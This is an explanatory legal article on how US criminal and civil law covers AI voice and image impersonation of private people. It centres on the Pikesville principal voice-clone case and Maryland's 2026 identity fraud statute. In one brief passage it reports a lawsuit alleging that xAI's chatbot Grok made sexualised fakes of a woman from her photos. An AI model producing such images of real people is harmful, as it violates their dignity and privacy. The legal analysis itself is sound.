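# How existing law fits harms from AI impersonation of private individuals

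## Private people, AI copies and the branches of law that may apply

AI impersonation means using a synthetic voice, image or video to make an identifiable real person appear to say or do something they did not. Politicians and film stars are the best-known targets, but the same tools work on people who are neither public officials nor famous, such as teachers, classmates and grandchildren. No single body of law covers the harms to them. In the United States, prosecutors and victims' lawyers have mostly adapted older crimes and civil claims to these cases as best they could. Since 2019, legislatures have added statutes aimed at synthetic media, some covering only sexual images and others covering almost any forged likeness.

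The common term for these fakes, "deepfake", dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated sexual videos. Scholars have not settled what it covers. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, reviewed 826 papers and found that some count wholly invented faces as deepfakes. The narrower idea of impersonation is more useful for legal purposes, because an invented face belongs to no one who could complain.

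### How little a copy needs

Early speech synthesis systems could reproduce only one speaker. Current ones can make a voice clone, which is synthetic audio of a particular person's voice saying new words, from about three seconds of speech, according to the survey of the field in *SPADE* (2026), a paper on detecting partly faked recordings. Many voicemail greetings are longer than that. Faces are about as easy to copy. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a face-swapping method that needs one decent picture and almost no setup. It ran slightly slower than real time, taking 11 to 12 minutes for a 10-minute video.

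AI voice clones are often good enough to fool listeners. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned 220 people from two recorded answers each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. Listeners who heard a real clip and a cloned clip of the same person thought they were the same speaker about 80% of the time. A second group, who heard single clips, identified the clones as AI about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The listeners were presumably strangers to the speakers, so the experiment doesn't show how a mother would do with her own child's voice. She might do better, or worse if the voice is crying on a bad line. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that clones made from more material, around four minutes per speaker,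 can sound as real as human voices.

Companies that sell voice-cloning tools do not always check whose voice a customer has uploaded. Consumer Reports, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, found that four of six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Axios reported in *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) that testers easily cloned a voice from publicly accessible audio on those four products, none of which had a technical mechanism requiring them to show that the speaker had agreed.

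Ordinary people may already be the main target of AI-made sexual images, at least in some places. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos from one board on the anonymous forum 4chan over six weeks in early 2026, and classified 55.8% of them as showing people who were not celebrities. Earlier studies had put the share at 4.7%. Some of that increase reflects where the researchers looked, since one of the main sites in the earlier work allowed only celebrity targets and this board has no such rule. But the images have also become easier to make. One photograph is now enough, whereas older face-swapping software required expertise. Building a reusable model of a particular person takes 20 images, a consumer-grade computer and 15 minutes, according to the Oxford Internet Institute (2025).

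The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes scammers posing as loved ones and fakes that damage people's reputations. It notes that reported incidents are rising, but that systematic data on the frequency and severity of these harms is limited.

### The person copied and the person deceived

Every AI impersonation copies someone's voice or likeness, and most also deceive someone into acting on the fake. The person copied and the person deceived are often different people, and the law may recognise a loss to only one of them.

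Suppose a caller clones a student's voice from a holiday video and phones the student's grandmother, who sends $8,000 to get him out of trouble that the caller invented. In a federal fraud case, she is the victim. *Artificial Intelligence and Weaponized Illusions* (Eichner, 2024), an article on how federal prosecutors should charge such schemes, likewise treats the person imitated as a third party and the victim as whoever knows that person and pays.

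Restitution, which is repayment that a court orders as part of a sentence, follows the same pattern. Under the federal mandatory restitution statute, published on govinfo, a fraud conviction triggers it only if an identifiable victim has suffered a physical injury or lost money. The grandson could try to claim that he is a victim, because the statute defines one as a person "directly and proximately harmed" by the offence. But the court can order the defendant to cover only certain losses, mainly lost or damaged property, the costs of a bodily injury, and income lost and expenses incurred by taking part in the case. *Restitution in Federal Criminal Cases*, a Congressional Research Service summary, gives the general rule as physical injury or loss of property. The grandmother therefore gets an order for $8,000, while the grandson, whose voice a stranger used to rob his family, probably gets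 nothing unless he missed work to testify.

American law has faced a similar problem with identity theft. The Office for Victims of Crime explains in *Expanding Services To Reach Victims of Identity Theft and Financial Fraud* (2010) that until 1998 the law defined victims of what is now called identity theft solely by financial loss, and the emphasis was often on banks. The Identity Theft and Assumption Deterrence Act of 1998 made it a crime against the person whose identity the thief used. A 2008 law let courts order payment for the time victims spend repairing the damage.

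An identity theft charge does slightly more for the grandson than a fraud charge does. The 1998 Act's list of identifiers, as reproduced by the Federal Trade Commission, includes a "voice print". But the term appears alongside fingerprints and iris images, so a defendant can argue that it means a measured biometric record, not a sound-alike. If the caller also gave the grandson's name, the prosecutor may not need to win that argument, because the list also includes names.

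The person copied can also suffer more than the person deceived. If someone fakes a recording to get a colleague sacked, the deceived employer may lose very little, while the colleague loses a job and a good reputation. Fraud law offers little help here because nobody has handed over money to the faker.

### Three routes, and what someone has to prove

In a criminal case, a government prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. The person copied may be involved only as a witness. In a civil suit, the person harmed brings the case, has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and can win money or a court order. But that person also has to find the faker and pay a lawyer, and the faker may be unable to pay damages. If the claim rests on a statute, the person may not be able to sue at all, because many criminal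 statutes contain no private right of action, the provision that lets a victim sue without waiting for a prosecutor.

The regulator is the least familiar of the three routes. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, has civil authority over unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, as it told Congress in testimony (Federal Trade Commission, 1999). That authority suits cases against companies. Consumer Reports argues that cloning products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law, which would make the toolmaker answerable even when nobody can find the caller. The agency's authority is much less suited to cases against an individual with a grudge, who may not be engaged in commerce. Under the 1998 identity theft law, the agency logged complaints, gave victims information and referred them elsewhere, while the Justice Department handled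 criminal enforcement.

A prosecutor or plaintiff must prove every element of a charge or claim, meaning each fact the law requires. If any element is not proved, the case fails, however harmful the conduct. Wire fraud, for example, requires a scheme to defraud or to get money or property by false pretenses, and an interstate or foreign wire transmission that carries it out (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Fraud by wire, radio, or television*, 2011). The maximum sentence is normally 20 years. The scheme does not have to succeed, so a caller who tries to defraud a grandmother can be prosecuted even if she hangs up before sending money, though there would be no loss for the court to order repaid.

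The main crimes and claims, which lawyers call legal theories, are these.

| Legal theory | Usual route | What it covers | Whose harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and stalking | Prosecution | Conduct, usually repeated, meant to harass or intimidate someone; federal cyberstalking covers electronic communications that cause, or could foreseeably cause, substantial emotional distress | The person targeted, often the person copied |
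| Fraud | Prosecution | Deceiving someone to get money or property | The person deceived |
| Identity theft | Prosecution | Using another person's identifying details without authority, in order to commit a further crime | The person copied |
| Defamation | Civil suit | Communicating a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation | The person copied |
| False light | Civil suit | Giving wide publicity to a false and highly offensive picture of someone | The person copied |
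| Emotional distress | Civil suit | Outrageous conduct that intentionally or recklessly causes severe distress | Whoever suffers the distress |
| Right of publicity | Civil suit | Using someone's name, likeness or voice without permission, usually for commercial ends | The person copied |
| Intimate-image crimes | Prosecution | Publishing sexual images of an identifiable person without consent, in newer laws including computer-made ones | The person copied |
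| General impersonation crimes | Prosecution | Posing as a real person, or passing off a forged likeness, to defraud or injure | Either |

The term "digital forgery" can cause confusion because federal and Pennsylvania law use it differently. In the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, it means a computer-made intimate image of a real person, while in Pennsylvania it is a general crime of passing off a forged likeness, sexual or not.

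Few of the older legal theories treat copying a person as a wrong in itself. They depend on what the faker intended, did with the copy or gained from it, so the same four facts repeatedly decide cases: intent, publication, commercial use and financial loss. Intent is most often the obstacle, because someone who made a fake as a joke may lack the purpose that a stalking or fraud charge requires, and identity theft requires a plan to commit another crime. Publication matters in reputation and privacy claims. Defamation requires an audience of at least one person besides the person copied, false light generally requires a wide audience, and a law against publishing sexual fakes may not cover someone who makes one and keeps it on a hard drive. The right of publicity usually requires commercial use. *Is This Real?* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes it as protection against unauthorized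 commercial appropriation of a person's identity, so it often won't cover a fake that isn't used to sell anything. Financial loss matters because fraud law exists to prevent it and restitution is best at repairing it.

Even the older impersonation crimes were limited in this way. Before 1998, prosecutors used "false personation", which the Office for Victims of Crime, quoting an existing definition, describes as assuming another's identity "to gain a benefit or avoid an expense". Someone who impersonates a person only to humiliate them gains no benefit and avoids no expense, at least in any ordinary sense.

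Eichner argues that federal lawmakers need no new laws against criminal deepfakes, because deepfake fraud is wire fraud combined with aggravated identity theft, which adds prison time for using another person's identity during certain felonies. This seems right, or nearly right, for schemes that take money. It does not apply to fakes made out of spite, where the prosecutor has no underlying fraud to charge.

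### Why it matters that the person is private

A private individual has one advantage in court. Since the Supreme Court decided *Gertz v. Robert Welch* in 1974, states have been free to let private people win a defamation case by proving that the speaker was careless about the truth, while officials and public figures must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Court reasoned partly that famous people can answer back. They have press offices and an audience, whereas a private person whose voice turns up on an offensive recording has to persuade an employer, a school or the neighbours, one at a time, that it is fake.

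Private people are at a disadvantage in almost every other way. A court can work out what an advertiser should have paid to use a celebrity's face, but a private person's face has no market value, so a right that protects commercial value may do little for them. Suing is also expensive, and a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will want a defendant with money, not a teenager or an anonymous account. For many private people, the only realistic route is therefore prosecution, which they do not control.

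The boundary between private and public people is not sharp. Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity. That rule is workable for sorting images, but courts use no such threshold. A school principal or a working voice actor can be private for one purpose and arguably public for another.

### State law and federal law

State law governs most American crimes and the civil claims in the table, so the same fake can have different legal consequences in neighbouring states. Some states, including Texas and Florida, do not recognise false light. States have also moved faster on new legislation. Wiley Rein reports that they are increasingly adopting both civil and criminal liability for AI-generated content that replicates a person's identity.

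Federal prosecutors need a federal statute that covers the conduct and a link to federal power, such as an interstate phone call or message. The link is usually easy to find online, but the statute is harder to find because Congress has legislated on particular wrongs (fraud, stalking, intimate images) and left reputation largely to the states. When federal and state laws both cover the same conduct, both governments may charge it. Free speech protections limit both governments, and they restrict the broadest impersonation laws most.

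The Constitution forbids punishing someone under a criminal law passed after they acted, and courts generally presume that new civil liabilities also apply only to later conduct. A victim whose case prompts a new statute will therefore usually not benefit from it.

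## The cloned voice of a Maryland principal: the prosecution and the 2026 statute

In January 2024, a recording spread around Baltimore County in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, seemed to insult Black students, Black teachers and Jewish parents. The recording was fake, made with an AI clone of his voice. The case became one of the first American prosecutions over an AI voice clone, and it led Maryland to create a new crime.

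Eiswert is a borderline private individual. He ran a public school, so one community knew him well, but hardly anyone outside it had heard of him. The fake wasn't used to take money from anyone, so fraud law was of little use.

### The recording and how police traced it

Darien joined the school system in 2023 as a social studies teacher and later became Pikesville's athletic director. Police alleged that he paid his roommate, a junior varsity coach, $1,910 in school funds for work the roommate never did as an assistant coach of the girls' soccer team. Eiswert looked into the payment. Price (2024), who covered the 17-page charging document for the *Baltimore Sun*, lists two other grievances that Eiswert described to police. Eiswert had reprimanded Darien for firing a long-serving coach without approval, and the school was not going to renew Darien's contract.

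The fullest account of how Darien made the clip comes from a statement of facts that a prosecutor read in court in 2025, reported in *‘Life will never be the same’* (Segelbaum and Griffin, 2025). Darien opened an account on a voice-cloning website, bought a subscription and uploaded audio of a private conversation he had with Eiswert in the principal's office in 2023. Someone then edited the output and added background noise.

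At about 10 p.m. on 16 January 2024, someone using an unfamiliar email address sent the recording to three Pikesville employees: Darien himself and two physical education teachers whom police described as his friends. The voice on the recording named one of these teachers as someone the school should never have hired. She sent the recording to several media outlets and to a student, who spread it quickly. It was on social media about half an hour after the email and soon reached a local crime Instagram account with 261,000 followers.

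The school system removed Eiswert from Pikesville. Angry callers overwhelmed the front desk, and the school brought in extra police and counsellors. Teachers feared that someone had hidden recording devices in the building, a reasonable fear given where the source audio came from. Eiswert received threats, and police guarded his house.

Eiswert told detectives on the day the clip began circulating that he thought it was an AI fake and that Darien was responsible. The detectives took three months to build a case. Records from Google and two phone companies led them to an internet address registered to Darien's grandmother, and the recovery number for the email account was Darien's. School network logs showed that he had opened OpenAI tools and Microsoft's Bing Chat three times, most recently the day before the email, though this proved little by itself. One forensic analyst found traces of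 AI-generated sound with later human editing. Another concluded that someone had joined several recordings together.

The most direct evidence came after the arrest. Police had a warrant for Darien's phone but could not unlock it for nine months. They later found that he had searched for "AI Voice Cloning", and they traced the website he used.

Officers arrested Darien on 25 April 2024 at Baltimore's main airport as he boarded a flight to Houston. They had stopped him over how he had packed a gun in his checked luggage, then found the warrant. He was released on a $5,000 bond.

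### Four charges for one recording

Scott Shellenberger, the county's elected prosecutor, told The Banner that his office had gone through the law books and realised "there's nothing there". The office charged Darien with theft, stalking, retaliating against a witness and disrupting school activities.

The theft charge concerned the school's $1,910, and Darien would have faced it even if he had never cloned anyone's voice. In outline, theft means taking someone's property, or getting it by deception, with the intent to keep it from them. A conviction would have supported the prosecution's account of the motive, but the victim would have been the school system.

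Stalking was the offense closest to what Eiswert went through. The Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2022) defines it as a malicious course of conduct that includes approaching or pursuing another person. The stalker must intend to cause serious emotional distress or fear of serious harm, or at least have reason to know that the conduct would cause either. Since October 2022 the definition has expressly included electronic communication. The maximum sentence is five years.

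Anyone could foresee that the recording would distress Eiswert. The difficulty is proving a "course of conduct", which state law defines as a persistent pattern made up of a series of acts over time (quoted in *Affirmative Action*, a policy page from the college MICA). Darien sent one recording in one email. Prosecutors could have counted his preparations as part of a series, but Eiswert didn't know about them, and other people did most of the sharing. The defence could also have argued that emailing Eiswert's staff is not "approaching or pursuing" him, although the word "includes" may mean that approaching is only an example.

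The witness retaliation charge depended on the soccer payment. Under the current text, published by FindLaw, the crime covers intentionally harming someone to get back at a victim or witness for testifying or reporting a crime. Maryland defines a witness as anyone who knows facts relating to a crime, so Eiswert probably qualified. But in *Tracy v. State*, the lead opinion of a divided state high court (Murphy, 2011) limited the offence to revenge for testimony or a report already given. Prosecutors would have had to show that Eiswert had reported a crime before the recording appeared, which may require more than an internal school inquiry, and that Darien was motivated by this report rather than by the impending loss of his contract. They might also have had to argue that a damaged reputation counts as "harm" under the section.

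That left the charge of disrupting school activities. The education code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes it a misdemeanour to "willfully disturb" the orderly running of a school's activities, administration or classes. The maximum penalty is six months in jail and a $2,500 fine. Prosecutors have used this law against children. *Another Brick in the Wall* (Marinelli, 2020), which argues for reforming the law, opens with a 14-year-old who left class, led administrators on a chase around a middle school and then refused to go to the principal's office.

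The charge fitted Pikesville because the recording had thrown the school into chaos, and Darien could hardly have expected otherwise. But the charge did not depend on what happened to Eiswert. If the same recording had quietly ended his career over the summer holidays, the charge would probably have failed. Shellenberger said his office would have had no clear way to prosecute if the target had not been a school principal.

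Identity fraud was already a crime in Maryland, but before 2026 it mainly covered people who assumed an identity to get something of value, obtain health care or information, avoid a debt or escape the police, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). A prosecutor could have argued that an end to the inquiry was a "benefit" to Darien, but that would have stretched the term, and the penalties for obtaining a benefit depended on its dollar value.

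Some lawyers saw no gap in the law. Stephen Saltzburg, a law professor and former Justice Department official, told The Baltimore Banner that existing law was adequate and that splicing words together on a tape recorder would raise the same issues. He is right that the software makes little legal difference, but a tape splicer would have been just as hard to charge, because Maryland had no general offence of framing someone by faking their words when no money was involved.

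### The plea and the sentence

On 28 April 2025 Darien entered an Alford plea to one count of disturbing school operations. In an Alford plea, a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but does not admit guilt. The court still records a conviction and passes sentence.

In return, prosecutors dropped the theft, stalking and retaliation charges, Lockman and Valera report in *Baltimore man takes plea deal after allegedly framing a former principal*. So no judge decided whether one faked recording can amount to stalking, or whether Eiswert counted as a witness. The theft allegation also remains unproven.

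Prosecutors asked for six months in jail, the maximum. Judge Jan Marshall Alexander sentenced Darien to four, citing his apology. Darien had qualified that apology by saying he never intended to harm anyone and had done what he thought was right. Even if the judge had rejected it, the sentence could have been only two months longer. On the day of the arrest, Shellenberger had complained that the charge "only carries a maximum sentence of 6 months" (quoted in Education Week, 2024). Darien later pleaded guilty in a separate federal case to sexually exploiting a child, The Banner reported.

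Eiswert became principal of another school in the county. He sued Darien and the school system, and The Banner reported that the case had settled. At the sentencing, Alexander said that much of the community would always see him differently, "whether it's deserved or not".

### What Senate Bill 8 makes a crime

Maryland needed two attempts to pass a new law. The Maryland General Assembly's *Forged Digital Likenesses* (2025), a bill, would have made it a crime to knowingly distribute certain forged likenesses, with up to three years in prison. It would also have treated the distribution as a statement that could support a defamation suit. Newsday reported that lawmakers did not pass a ban on AI impersonation that year, although Shellenberger spoke in favour of one. State senator Katie Fry Hester had also introduced a bill to expand the identity fraud law. She reintroduced the bill in 2026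 as Senate Bill 8.

This time it passed the Senate 45–0 and the House 132–0, according to the legislative history in the Maryland General Assembly's *Criminal Law* (2026). The governor signed it on 12 May, and it took effect on 1 October 2026 as Chapter 445. Unlike Pennsylvania, which has a separate crime of digital forgery, Maryland added its offence to the identity fraud statute.

The main new offence in the Maryland General Assembly's final text is a felony that prohibits using artificial intelligence or a "deepfake representation" to "cause harm to another by impersonating" or falsely depicting someone, or by claiming to represent them. The defendant must act knowingly, wilfully and with fraudulent intent. The person harmed can be the person copied or somebody else, so the offence can cover both a framed principal and a grandmother who sends money to someone using a clone of her grandson's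 voice. A second part of the felony covers creating or distributing "false records" to harm someone, obtain their personal information or gain something of value.

The bill as introduced was broader, covering anyone who impersonated a person with fraudulent intent and meant to "defraud, mislead, or cause harm". The Maryland General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 8* replaced those words with the present ones. The change seems to require that harm actually occur, especially since the part about false records still expressly refers to intent and the impersonation part does not. Hester emphasized intent instead, telling The Banner that it is what matters and that the words "to cause harm" protected free speech. Her reading is possible because "use AI to cause harm" can describe a purpose as well as a result.

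The difference would matter if a school exposed a fake within an hour, before it harmed anyone. If the impersonation part of the felony requires actual harm, prosecutors could not use it in that case. They would have to argue that a fake recording is a "false record", a term the section does not define, or bring a lesser charge.

"Harm" means physical injury, serious emotional distress or economic damages. The maximum sentence is five years in prison and a $10,000 fine if there is one victim, and ten years and $15,000 if there are two or more. The act also created two misdemeanours that do not require the use of AI, each punishable by up to a year in prison and a $500 fine. One is using a person's identifying information, without consent and with fraudulent intent, to cause harm. The other is assuming someone's identity with fraudulent intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce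 them.

The statute does not specify who counts as a victim, although the answer can double the maximum sentence. On the Pikesville recording, the principal's cloned voice seemed to be addressing someone called Kathy. Many listeners took this to be Kathy Albert, the vice principal, who told police that the conversation never happened. According to The Banner, Albert has also sued over emotional distress she says the episode caused. If she counts as a second victim, the maximum here would be ten years. On that reading, a fake that disrupts a whole workplace will often have more than one victim.

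The Maryland Office of the Public Defender's *Position on Proposed Legislation* (2026) objected that the felony could punish minor harm severely. In its example, a student who fakes a recording of the principal cancelling school might face ten years if two parents miss a day's work to stay home. The office was commenting on an earlier draft, but the amendment didn't remove this problem, because a lost day's pay can still be economic damage and the felony has no lower tier for small losses. The requirement of fraudulent intent may help a student who was only joking.

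The office also worried about people who forward a fake without knowing it is fake. The final text should protect them because it applies only to someone who acts knowingly and with fraudulent intent. The teacher who sent the Pikesville clip to a student would be guilty only if she knew it was fake and meant to deceive people.

Victims of the felony can also sue whoever committed it. They do not have to wait for a conviction, because the right to sue covers any act that "would constitute" a violation. A court can order the person to stop and grant "any other appropriate relief", which presumably includes damages, although the act does not mention them. The right to sue does not extend to the two misdemeanours.

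A criminal court can order ordinary restitution, and the identity fraud statute lets it add specific costs, such as those of clearing a victim's credit history or medical records or contesting a debt. These additions help someone whose bank details were stolen, but not a principal who has to convince parents that he isn't a racist.

### Whether it would cover the Pikesville recording

Prosecutors can't use the new law against Darien for a recording he made in 2024. If someone did the same thing today, the possible sentence would be at least ten times as long as the one Darien faced for disrupting the school. The state would not have to prove any disruption, and the target could work anywhere. The defence would still have three serious arguments.

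The statute does not define "fraudulent intent", and the older parts of the identity fraud law mostly pair the phrase with some kind of gain. A defence lawyer could argue that a person who fakes a recording out of spite is malicious but not fraudulent.

The more convincing reading is that the defendant must intend to deceive. The legislature attached the phrase to harming, harassing and intimidating people, and listed obtaining a benefit separately. If every defendant had to be after a benefit, much of the new wording would be pointless. Maryland's association of prosecutors took the same view in *Testimony for SB0008*, a packet of written testimony that opens with Plante (2026). It told lawmakers that the bill targeted conduct "intended to deceive others into believing the material is authentic", and pointed to the Pikesville recording.

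The defence could reply that lawmakers deliberately removed "defraud, mislead" from the bill, and that courts often resolve a real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. But lawmakers probably removed "mislead" because the Motion Picture Association, whose submission is in the same packet as Plante's, had asked them to, fearing that the word would cover parody and satire. The Pikesville recording was neither, since its maker added background noise to make it convincing, and the anonymous email went to Darien too, as if he were hearing it for the first time. He also stood to gain if the recording ended the inquiry into the payment. A case of pure spite, with no job or investigation involved, would be harder to fit within the statute.

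The act's definition of a deepfake representation includes "an audio recording". But the recording must also be "indistinguishable from an actual and identifiable human being", and the act defines that phrase as "an image an ordinary person would conclude is of" a real, identifiable person. Read literally, the second definition covers only images and so excludes audio recordings.

A court would probably not read it so literally. Maryland courts try to give every word of a statute some effect, a rule that Murphy relied on in *Tracy*, and the literal reading would give the words "an audio recording" no effect. Prosecutors could also avoid the definition by charging the use of "artificial intelligence", which the felony provision lists as an alternative.

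That definition has a weakness too. Maryland borrowed it from a law on state procurement, and it describes systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". Abrams (2026), in *Senate Bill 8*, a letter from the attorney general's consumer protection division, warned that this may not clearly cover systems that generate content. She suggested a broader definition, but the legislature kept the old one. Abrams acknowledged that generating content is technically a form of prediction, and a court may well agree.

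Prosecutors need to satisfy only one of the two definitions, so a voice clone probably qualifies. Someone who splices real recordings together by hand has used no AI, so a case against them would depend entirely on whether audio can be a deepfake representation. The misdemeanours don't require meeting either definition, but they carry a much lower maximum sentence.

The definition of harm does not include damage to someone's reputation. In her testimony, Hester described reputational harm as one of the dangers of AI impersonation, but listed it under emotional and psychological distress. In *Testimony in Support of HB184*, which addresses the matching House bill, Yelin (2026), a University of Maryland policy expert, likewise said that a deepfake must result in physical injury, severe emotional distress or financial hardship.

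Eiswert could probably meet that test. He received threats, needed police at his home and told the court more than a year later that he was only beginning to heal. Economic loss might be harder to show, since the school system kept employing him. But the list does not include the lasting damage the judge described, which was that people would permanently see him differently. If parents at another school believed a similar recording, but the principal kept her job and coped reasonably well, she would have suffered no harm on the most natural reading of the act, even though her reputation was badly damaged.

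## The principal's lawsuit: defamation, false light and emotional distress

Maryland's new crime does not cover damage to reputation, but the tort (civil wrong) of defamation does, so Eiswert could sue without waiting for a new statute. On 7 January 2025, three weeks before Darien's criminal trial was due to begin, he filed a complaint in Baltimore County Circuit Court seeking more than $75,000.

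### Whom Eiswert sued

The Banner lists the defendants as Darien, the school system, its superintendent, its head of human resources, a former investigations supervisor and the two teachers who received the recording along with Darien. Eiswert sued Darien and the teachers for defamation and the school system for negligence, according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. K-12 Dive reports a defamation claim against the school system as well. Law&Crime's *Refused to correct the record* also reports federal civil rights claims. The reported counts do not include false light or emotional distress.

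The case later moved to federal court, presumably because the civil rights claims entitled the defendants to move it there. It settled in October 2025, before any reported ruling on whether the claims were sound. The court record did not give the terms, and the school system said it could not share them. The Banner filed a public records request, but no figure appears to have been released since. One may still be released. In September 2026 a judge ordered another Maryland school board to release its separation agreement with a former superintendent (Bowie, 2026, *Eastern Shore school board paid $525,000 for superintendent to leave*).

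The school system was the defendant worth suing because Darien probably couldn't pay. He had a public defender in the criminal case, and federal agents arrested him on the child exploitation charges less than three weeks after Eiswert sued. *Ex-Pikesville athletic director at center of AI case sentenced* (Segelbaum, 2026) reports that he faced a minimum of 15 years on the count he admitted, and WCBM's *Former Baltimore County athletic director sentenced for child exploitation crimes* (2026) puts the sentence at two decades. Even with a large verdict against Darien, Eiswert might have collected almost nothing. A school system has a budget and usually some insurance, although Maryland lets a county school board claim immunity above its policy limit, or above $400,000 if it insures itself.

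An employer is normally liable for an employee's wrongdoing only when it falls within the scope of the job. Framing a principal is not part of an athletic director's job, so Eiswert's lawyers had to accuse the school system of its own failings.

The complaint first addressed Darien's hiring. He had applied with two résumés under two different names, and the complaint cited a Banner investigation that found at least 16 false claims in them. The superintendent blamed loopholes in the hiring process and insisted that staff had followed the rules. Even if they hadn't, Eiswert would have had trouble linking the hiring to the harm. A negligent hiring claim generally requires that the employer could have foreseen the sort of injury that followed, and invented master's degrees, though a sign of dishonesty, gave the school system little reason to expect that Darien would clone someone's voice. Eiswert's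 complaints to his superiors about Darien's conduct at Pikesville might have been better evidence, since they supported a claim that the system was careless in keeping him on.

The lawyers also criticized the school system's response to the recording. Within 48 hours, they alleged, Eiswert's union had given the system an expert analysis which found the recording "substantially altered" at a minimum. The system still locked him out of his email and didn't tell the public the clip was fake. The superintendent called the comments "deeply disturbing" but said nobody had verified the recording. According to the complaint, condemning the words implied they were genuine.

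That is a difficult defamation claim, because the superintendent attached a caveat and staying silent doesn't count as making a statement. Dan Engler, a Maryland teacher, had a stronger claim in a case that didn't involve AI. He sued after his school sent an email attributing a racist remark to him. A jury awarded him more than $500,000, according to FOX 5 DC's *Former Bethesda-Chevy Chase teacher wins $500K settlement after racism allegations*. Fox News reports that the jury found the school board liable for defamation but cleared the principal. Engler's school had put the accusation in writing, allegedly before it finished investigating, whereas Baltimore County never quite said that Eiswert had spoken the words.

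The civil rights claim had a different weakness. Eiswert's lawyers argued that his removal violated due process, the fair procedure a government must follow before it takes certain rights away. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a government does not violate due process by damaging someone's reputation unless the person also loses something more concrete, such as a job. Eiswert was still a principal after his removal from the school. The claim was probably worth including anyway, because federal law lets a court order the defendant to pay the legal fees of a plaintiff who wins a civil rights case.

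### Whether a fake recording is a false statement

To win a defamation case, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant made a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm.

A voice clone passed off as genuine should count as a statement in defamation law, though this is not obvious. Darien circulated a sound file, not an article accusing Eiswert of racism, and a defence lawyer could argue that a sound file asserts nothing. The email's subject line, "Pikesville Principal — Disturbing Recording", came close to an assertion, but the lawyer's argument should fail even without it. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court accepted that inventing a quotation and attributing it to a real person can be defamatory, partly because readers treat a person's own words as the best evidence against them. A voice clone is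 an invented quotation in the speaker's own voice. Anyone who passes it off as genuine is making a factual claim that the person said those words, which a court can find true or false.

The result changes if the audience knows the clip is fake. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would take the material as stating actual facts, so parody is usually safe. Futurism describes "slander pages" where students post AI videos ridiculing their teachers, some with more than 100,000 likes. One video labelled a teacher a "predator". If viewers can tell that such a video is AI-made, the teacher has to argue that the label is a real accusation, not just an insult. Defamation law does not compensate people for ridicule that nobody believes, even though the humiliation may be much the same.

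Sexual images raise the same difficulty. A class action filed against xAI in January 2026 alleges that the company's chatbot, Grok, made sexualised fakes from photos the plaintiff had posted, and that the fakes gave the false impression she was "actually photographed" that way. The law firm Quinn Emanuel described the case as in its earliest stages. The false-impression theory seems sound for strangers who come across the image later, but weak for the user who requested it.

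A defamation plaintiff, unlike a prosecutor under Maryland's new felony law, doesn't have to prove that anyone used AI. Berman's *A Deep Dive Into the Pikesville, MD, Racist/Antisemitic Deepfake Audio* describes a pretrial hearing in the criminal case at which the forensic expert Catalin Grigoras could not say whether software or a human editor had made the clip. He could say that it was not an original recording, because it had six major breaks in the sound and the voice went 44 seconds without a breath. The judge remarked that whether the clip was made with AI or edited by hand was a question for the jury and did not really matter. It would matter even less in a defamation case, where Eiswert would only have to show that he never said the words.

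### Fault, and whether a principal is private

The lower standard that *Gertz* allows for private plaintiffs matters mainly against people who pass a fake on, since the person who made it obviously knows it is false. Eiswert's complaint alleged that the two teachers made no effort to authenticate the recording. A jury could find that careless, which is enough when the plaintiff is private. If the plaintiff were a public official, a failure to check would not be enough by itself.

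Eiswert might not have counted as a private individual. A Maryland middle school principal told Banerji (2024), in *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats*, that she is legally a public figure, and some case law supports her. In *Kapiloff v. Dunn* (1975), a Maryland appeals court treated a high school principal as a public official in a suit over newspaper coverage of his work. Georgia's highest court reached the opposite conclusion about a principal in *Ellerbee v. Mills* (1992). A clip of a principal apparently insulting his own students is closely related to how he does his job, so the defendants would have had a reasonable argument that Eiswert was not a private individual. A student or school cook in the same position could much more easily show that they were.

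News outlets can also spread a fake, but even private plaintiffs have difficulty winning lawsuits against them. Poynter, a journalism institute, calls defamation cases against news outlets notoriously difficult to win.

A principal can seek defamation damages even if she was neither fired nor demoted. Under *Gertz*, actual injury includes humiliation, mental anguish and lost standing in the community, and a plaintiff who proves a knowing lie may also seek punitive damages. Adam Blaylock, a school lawyer, told Banerji that such a principal would be "hard pressed to show damages". He may be right about what a jury might do, but he understates what the law allows. A principal who kept her job and coped well would probably fall outside Maryland's felony, but she could still sue for defamation.

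### False light and the other person on the recording

False light covers some fakes that embarrass people without discrediting them. Suppose someone clones a widower's voice and posts a fake recording of him tearfully describing his wife's last days. Nobody thinks less of him, so he has no defamation claim. He could still have a false light claim if the recording reached a wide audience, a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and whoever posted it knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

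A false light claim is least useful where courts regard it as a copy of defamation. Courts in Texas and Florida rejected it largely for that reason, and because they feared it would restrict speech without defamation law's safeguards. Maryland recognises it, but in *Piscatelli v. Van Smith* (2012) the state's highest court held that such a claim must meet the same legal standards as a defamation claim, so the widower might lose there too.

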